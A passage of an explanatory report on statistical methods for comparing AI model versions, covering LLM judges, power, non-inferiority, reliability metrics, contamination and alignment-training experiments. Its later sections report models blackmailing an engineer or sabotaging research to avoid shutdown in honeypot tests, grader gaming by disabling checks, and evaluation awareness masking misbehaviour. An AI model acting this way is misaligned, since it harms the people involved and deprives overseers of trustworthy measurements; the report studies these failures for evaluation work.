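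The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that the standard tools for such models come from human testing. AI benchmarks typically have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human tests, and the test-takers' capabilities may be skewed or clustered. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* lists small benchmarks and large numbers of models among the conditions in which AI 800-3 favours a GLMM. The retailer has two versions and 500 cases, so the paired comparison is probably enough. If it later ran every case several times, it could use a model like the one in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a published claim about mathematics questions. That model estimates the effect of changing the questions while allowing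 question templates to differ in difficulty. The retailer would instead estimate the effect of changing the version of the assistant.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the marks are correct. Marking 1,000 conversations for every update is expensive, so many developers have a second language model do it. Two numbers describe this judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of good conversations it passes.

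Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 5% of B's conversations. The flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.78, or about 3.8%. In a test of 500, that means about 19 real failures. The judge catches 15 of them, misses four, and wrongly flags ten of the 481 good conversations. A flawless assistant would still show a failure rate of 2%, so a team that tried to get below 2% would be working on the judge's errors.

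*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests, and adds an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. The retailer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity only by having staff mark a sample of the same conversations. If that sample contained 100 real failures and 200 good conversations, the paper's variance formula would put B's true failure rate between 0.4% and 7.3%. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because a small error in it has a large effect on the estimate when failures are rare.

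With so wide an interval, the judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of human marks directly on test conversations. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to beat human marking alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a smaller model was accurate enough to do so.

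If the same judge marks both versions and makes the same errors on each, the comparison is still fairly reliable. The false alarms mostly cancel, and the difference in flagged rates is 0.78 times the true difference. A fall in the flagged rate from 8% to 5% would mean a true fall from 7.7% to 3.8%, so the raw figures would understate B's improvement.

Replacing the judge between versions removes this protection. Suppose version A truly fails 7.7% of the time and the first judge reports 8%. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.995, would report 0.60 × 0.077 + 0.005 × 0.923, or 5.1%. Almost all of B's apparent improvement would appear even if the assistant had not changed. New instructions for the judge, or an unannounced update by its supplier, could have the same effect. The remedy is to keep A's conversations and have the new judge mark them along with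 B's.

Even an unchanged judge may favour one version over another. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that, in some studies, automated judges tended to give higher marks to models from their own family. If only version B uses a model from the judge's family, part of its lead may come from this bias.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, and the interval again excluded the true difference. The judge marked Qwen's answers much more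 accurately than Gemma's, and the shared correction magnified the error this caused.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays valid when the share of correct answers changes between the staff-marked sample and the test. They state that it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's result shows that this assumption can fail when the model changes. Fiedler had more success with a method that starts from human marks on a sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine them. In biology, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true lead. The retailer's staff should therefore mark a sample from A and another from B, and check that the judge's error rates are similar and reasonably low in both.

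### Failures that a test may never contain

If none of B's 500 conversations reveals another customer's data, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the retailer had proved that leaks cannot happen. The results table in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly lists a score of "100.0 ± 0.0" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 mathematics problems. Thirty problems without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on similar problems.

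That figure is the highest failure rate that would still give a system a 5% chance of getting through all 500 cases without a failure. If the cases are independent and the system fails at rate p, that chance is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. This rate is the 95% upper limit. When a test finds no failures, three divided by the number of cases approximates the limit. At 10,000 conversations a week, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 weekly leaks.

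This test would probably miss the earlier example of an address leak in one conversation in 10,000, because a version with that fault would pass all 500 cases 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 conversations without a leak. That is three weeks of its real traffic, which is one reason to count failures per conversation after release as well. Staff can also try to provoke leaks on purpose. This finds faults much faster, but the share of attacks that succeed is not an estimate of how often ordinary customers would encounter a leak.

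### How many cases, and how many metrics

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. The retailer can work out in advance how many cases it needs for a power of 80%, when it counts a result as significant at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference on one case / (difference)²

To detect a three-point fall when the versions disagree on 5% of cases, an organisation needs about 430 paired cases. With separate samples, it would need about 1,060 for each version. Detecting a one-point fall takes nine times as many paired cases, roughly 3,900. Miller's example, which assumes that scores vary much more from question to question, requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Repeated runs can partly make up for a small test. In another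 of his examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A team that checks many metrics is likely to find differences that aren't real. With 20 independent metrics and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of factual recall in language models, uses exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. B's p-value of 0.004 would not be significant under this correction if it were the smallest of 20, because the threshold would be 0.05/20, or 0.0025. It would still be significant if the retailer had named the failure rate as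 its main metric before the test.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding. A team that can tolerate a few can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests and reports the rest separately as exploratory. In *HiBayES* (2025), also from the AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues argue that no correction is necessary if one multilevel model, a relative of the GLMM, estimates all the results together, so that each informs the others. This is reasonable for ten sets of similar reasoning questions but less convincing for a retailer's metrics, because there is little reason to expect the rate of leaked addresses to resemble the rate of misquoted prices.

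Corrections of this kind guard against false claims of success, but they also make real declines harder to detect. A manager who uses one to dismiss a rise in leaks may therefore ignore real harm.

### Showing that nothing got worse

Version B may have reduced its failures by passing more conversations to staff, including ones it could have settled itself. In the 500 cases, A passes on 10 conversations unnecessarily and B passes on 12. The versions differ on 10 cases, with only B making this error in six and only A in four. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.75, so the developers might report "no significant change".

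*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) states that failing to find an effect does not by itself establish that there is none. Small tests often miss real effects. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 papers and found no strong evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not establish that those four are as good as Gemini.

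A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the retailer decides how much worse B could acceptably be, say one percentage point more unnecessary handovers. It accepts that B is "no worse" only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. Here the estimated increase is 0.4 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.6, so the retailer cannot claim that B is no worse, because the data are compatible with 160 extra handovers a week. If the versions are equally good and disagree on 2% of cases, the retailer would need about 1,600 cases to have an 80% chance of passing the test. To claim that B is neither worse nor better, it would run an equivalence test, in which the whole interval must lie within a margin on both sides of zero.

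Requiring the whole interval to fall on the safe side also makes sense for a release limit. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety threshold of 25% correct answers on a test of some worrying capability, and ask whether anyone would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. An estimate that close to the threshold can't show which side the system is on.

Statistics can't determine the margin, so the retailer has to choose it and defend the choice to the people who would be harmed if the assistant got worse. One point may be fine for unnecessary handovers and far too much for leaked addresses. Margins can also add up. If each of five successive updates makes the assistant 0.9 points worse, each could pass a sufficiently large test with a one-point margin, but the assistant would end up 4.5 points worse than version A. To catch this, the retailer has to keep A's results and compare each new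 version with A as well as with the version before it.

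## Repeated benchmark tests across model versions

A retailer that keeps every version's scores may be able to spot a slow decline, or a steady rise that is hard to attribute to luck. Over a long series, however, newer models may have been trained on the test questions, and the test may become too easy to tell versions apart. A score that people interpret as a measure of safety may also be rising only because the models have become more capable.

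### Two years of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reliability has risen along with capability across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database.

The study used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings, so it resembles the retailer's assistant. The main analysis uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contain errors.

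The agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent after it finished how confident it was, and had a language model check its actions against a list of rules. From these tests they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

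| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
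| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tools |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
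| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still score well on average.

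Two agents can each succeed 60% of the time but have very different outcome consistency. Suppose one always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Its probability of passing a task, p, is always either 1 or 0, so (2p − 1)² is 1 for every task, and the agent's outcome consistency is also 1. The other agent has a 60% chance of passing each task, so each task scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A company could give the consistent agent the 60 tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff, but it could not safely give the inconsistent agent any task.

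An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. In five runs, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each task will sometimes pass a task every time by luck, and its measured consistency would average about 0.23 instead of the true value of 0.04. With ten runs, it would average about 0.14. A team that doubled its runs between two versions could therefore see measured consistency fall even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

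Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and the resources they used on the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which would make their runs differ more.

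Two metrics did improve clearly. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was still an incorrect charge or refund. Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily make it easier to predict which tasks an agent will fail. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its failures from its successes. The ability to make that distinction, called discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. The retailer therefore couldn't assume that a newer model would be better at recognising which conversations to pass to staff.

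The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement. Where the models allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness in word choice, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, so the trend may have changed in late 2026. The conference version is the better source for comparing figures, because an earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency.

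When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty airline tasks, almost every agent's measured predictability improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A team that corrects its answer key between tests of two versions would see a similar improvement even if the system had not changed.

### Almost always right, and always right

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. They accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks. On easy questions, the best models are now close to perfect, so researchers can check how much inconsistency remains there.

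*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four variants four times.

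Some drop is inevitable, as with the eight answers in a chat. If errors were independent, a model with a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give 16 correct answers only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, has that accuracy but scores 92.4% when all 16 answers must be correct. Much like the consistent agent in the earlier example, it fails nearly the same questions each time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always fails and half from questions that it fails only sometimes.

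Versions also differ more on the stricter measure. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, single-try accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the share of families with 16 correct answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. Most of the gain in that share comes from better answers rather than from the drop in refusals (from 1.9% of tries to 0.6%). If refusals and other missing answers count as correct, the share still rises from 54.7% to 76.9%.

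Kelly and colleagues tested these questions on a panel of models while writing them and kept only those that at least one model got wrong, so models look worse on them than they would on everyday easy questions. Comparing a panel model with a newer one would also exaggerate progress, because the questions were selected using the panel's failures. Sixteen of the 18 models appeared after the questions were collected, so comparisons among them are safer. The results also do not show that the models are less reliable than people. Human testers answered the 136 original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody measured how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

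### Whether safety scores only track capability

*Humanity's First Exam* is explicitly about reliability on simple tasks. Many other benchmarks are labelled as safety benchmarks, but their scores, such as BBQ accuracy, may largely reflect capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad check of whether they do, but it tested models that are now far out of date, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral.

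They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put these on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

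| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the passage | Fewer wrong answers about social groups | 0.77 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | More resistance to attacks | −0.31 |
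| BBQ, answer not stated | Less reliance on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability as closely as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues found similarly close tracking in around half of the safety benchmarks. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The smaller correlations are less informative because, with 26 models, two unrelated rankings would typically give a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction, so −0.31 could easily be due to chance.

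The choice of metric can determine the result. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a direct measure of calibration error. Two perfectly calibrated agents can get different Brier scores. On the scale in the first table, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets 0.76, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% gets 0.91. The overall reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues uses the Brier score to measure predictability. This should help more accurate models, but the overall score still rose only a little.

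*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge which records of agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). In the audit's copy, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is

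2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Labelling every record unsafe scores 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they can all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer could raise any of their scores to 0.69 by making the model label every record unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives this constant answer only 0.5.

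R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared R-Judge with AgentHarm. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model result is also unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39. An organisation with seven versions of its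 own system should be just as wary of apparent trade-offs between its metrics.

AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts an agent as safe when the agent attempts a harmful task and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. A later version that was better at finishing tasks could get a worse AgentHarm score without being more willing to do harm. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and treat their analysis as exploratory. These limits don't affect the F1 result, which follows from the formula.

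A safety gain that comes with greater capability can still be real. If version B gives better advice about overheating batteries because it understands customers' messages better, those customers are safer. A statistical adjustment for capability would remove this gain along with the false ones. Ren and colleagues accept that when a benchmark captures a safety property and tracks capability closely, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

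They don't accept that this must reduce overall risk. The more capable models in their study also had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Companies may also give a system more power when it makes fewer errors. If the retailer raised the assistant's refund limit from $50 to $500, each remaining mistake could cost ten times as much.

For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as refugees without papers. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Opus 4.8, the score for advice that the person could follow rose from 2.92 to 3.63, while the safety score went from 2.95 to 2.86. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the first score rose from 2.75 to 4.17 and the safety score rose from 2.59 to 3.08. Most of that safety gain concerned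 physical harm.

The correlation between benchmark scores and capability matters most when a developer credits a safety technique with an improvement. To support that claim, the developer needs to compare the model with an equally capable one that lacks the technique. A customer who only wants to know whether the new version is safer needs a test that measures the right property, plus separate tests for the dangers that grow with capability.

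### Keeping the series comparable

Two NIST documents from 2026 give practical advice on automated benchmarks. NIST AI 800-2, from CAISI, covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30 as an initial public draft, with comments due by March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

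The second document is *Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

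A test is contaminated when a model has already seen its questions or answers. This tends to bias a series of scores upwards, because a public test stays the same while each new model trains on more recent data, which is more likely to include it. A model can also find the answers during the test. NIST has recorded models looking up walkthroughs of security challenges online. It distinguishes this from "grader gaming", where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks in a programming task.

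The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private, cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and reading the records of what models did. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. If a later model improved far more on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination would be the likely cause. Outsiders can also test models on data that developers never see, as NIST has started to do, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

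A test is saturated when the best versions score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each of the top 12 models has at least a 99.3% chance of getting one or more of its 16 tries right, so that measure cannot rank them. A flat score on a saturated test is little evidence of whether a model has changed between versions, because a version could get better or worse at harder cases without its score changing. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to check a test's difficulty before choosing it.

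One remedy is to apply a stricter measure to the same questions, as Kelly and colleagues did. Another is to write harder questions, but that starts a new series of results. To connect the two series, the retailer would also have to test the last model version from the old series on the new questions.

Repeated runs are useful even when a test isn't saturated. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the study of agents, criticises the draft for treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement and evaluators to stop presenting a single run as evidence of reliable capability. The international document recommends several runs per question, within the evaluator's budget.

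Test settings can change a score as much as a new model does. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and more reasoning costs more. Raising this setting from low to high lifted Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5% on the measure that requires 16 correct answers. The setting may even determine which of two versions looks better:

| Share of families with all 16 answers correct | Low effort | Highest effort |
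|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% | 92.4% |

The newer version scores nine points higher than the older one at the highest effort setting, but almost seven points lower at low effort. Each figure has a margin of error of four to seven points, so the reversal may be due to chance. But a company that runs its assistant at low effort to save money has no reason to expect the improvement measured at the highest effort.

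Under the international guidance, evaluators should score every version with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and other settings to find the best that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. To compare versions as customers would meet them, the retailer should use the settings that it will use in service. It should also record which supplier runs the model, because the same model may have different capabilities with different suppliers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a similar rule for systems already in use, which is to document any change to the model, prompt or tools and retest whatever it affects.

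To stop developers from fitting a prompt to the test, the International Network advises splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at earlier. The retailer would then have 100 to 150 of its 500 conversations for the final test, but it needs about 430 to detect a three-point fall in failures. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. The retailer would do better to tune on about 50 conversations and keep the rest for the final test.

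Newer models may also be better at noticing when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and may behave differently when they do. The international guidance recommends that evaluators report any case in which a model mentions being tested. It also notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

Finally, the provider may withdraw the old version. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their main tests, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. Anyone who tried to rerun the older model would have compared the newer one with itself. The retailer therefore needs to get version A's scores while that version is still available, and it should store the version number, settings and prompts with A's conversations.

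## Controlled before-and-after experiments

Version B of the retailer's assistant has a new model and a clearer refund policy to consult. Comparing it with version A can't show which change raised the number of correct refund answers from 140 to 160 out of 200. To find out, the retailer can build the two missing combinations and give all four assistants the same questions, with the same settings and markers. The results might look like this:

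| Correct answers out of 200 | Old policy text | Clearer policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 140 | 156 |
| New model | 143 | 160 |

Replacing the text adds 16 or 17 correct answers, and replacing the model adds three or four. On these figures, most of the gain came from the new text, although the developers credited the new model. If each change alone had left the score near 140, the gain would have depended on making both changes.

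### Comparing trained models

To show that a training method improved a model, a developer has to compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the method and one without. The second copy should usually get the same amount of training on other material, because almost any extra training changes how a model behaves.

Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same method can produce noticeably different models. Suppose a supplier trains three copies of a model with a new method and three without it. The copies trained with the method misbehave in 4%, 7% and 10% of test cases, and the others in 9%, 12% and 15%. The average is five percentage points lower with the method, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −2 to 12 points. Testing each copy on more cases would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty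 comes from differences between training runs, so the supplier would need to train more copies. Few companies can afford to repeat the training of their largest models, so they tend to experiment on smaller ones and assume that the results also apply to the larger ones.

The test also has to be held out, meaning that nobody used it to train or tune the system. Some held-out tests are much more demanding than others. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a program that learns to recognise forks. A familiar kind of fork seen from a familiar angle is barely a new case, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is much harder to recognise. A developer who wants to claim a general improvement needs some of these harder tests, as well as checks that the method did not damage anything else.

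### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of such comparisons at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to reduce what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios, models that could act on their own sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. One model, for example, learned from a company's emails that an engineer was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. The main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of staged temptation, or "honeypot": blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

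Most of the experiments gave further training to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had finished the initial training of both models before it published the scenarios, so the initial training data could not have included them. Without further training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
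|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show how much the content of the answers mattered. The assistant always declined to misbehave in both sets, but the answers in the third row came from a model given extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty. Kutasov and colleagues removed these instructions before training. They also repeated some of the measurements with each dataset cut to 8,000 conversations and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

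In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the honeypots the model itself has to act. Training on the advice set matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data. Kutasov and colleagues then tested the process used to produce the set by leaving out individual steps. Claude had drafted each answer, then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than an untreated one. When they instead left out the step in which Claude improved the users' questions, the model misbehaved 2% of the time, which was within the margin of error.

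The 85-million-token set and the advice set performed equally well on the honeypots, but their results differed in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on the advice set had the best overall score of those compared. The test-like training had therefore made the honeypots less useful, because a low score on them was no longer a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, draws the same lesson.

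Other comparisons changed what the model learned before its training as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, while a baseline copy skipped this stage. Both then had the same general chat training. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, four versions of a smaller model went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The versions that behaved better at the start remained better behaved than the others.

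The record of Anthropic's released models is weaker evidence of what caused the improvement. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials and that every model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. But Anthropic changed much else about its training over that period, and it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures and they lack systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models grow.

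### How far improvements carry over

Seven months later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026), the head of another line of work at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carried over to particular tests and some that did not.

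OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a failure with a method similar to Anthropic's training on documents. OpenAI trained copies of a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad examples made the model worse in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the two kinds of document gave similar results. OpenAI calls the results early and thinks other versions of the method might work better. The models, documents and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Until someone varies them one at a time, a company that adopts either method has to test it on its own model.

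The widest set of checks comes from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next. For privacy violations, for example, the agents used three public benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

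The agents had selected their methods by these scores, so Chen and colleagues also tested the strongest methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three, and the models largely kept their general capabilities. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the results don't show that such agents could fix a failure nobody knows how to measure.

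### When a model recognises the test

Any improvement on a staged test may only reflect greater evaluation awareness, meaning that the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1% of the time when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. If training raises its recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls by more than three-quarters, to 1.9%, even though the model will behave no better with real users.

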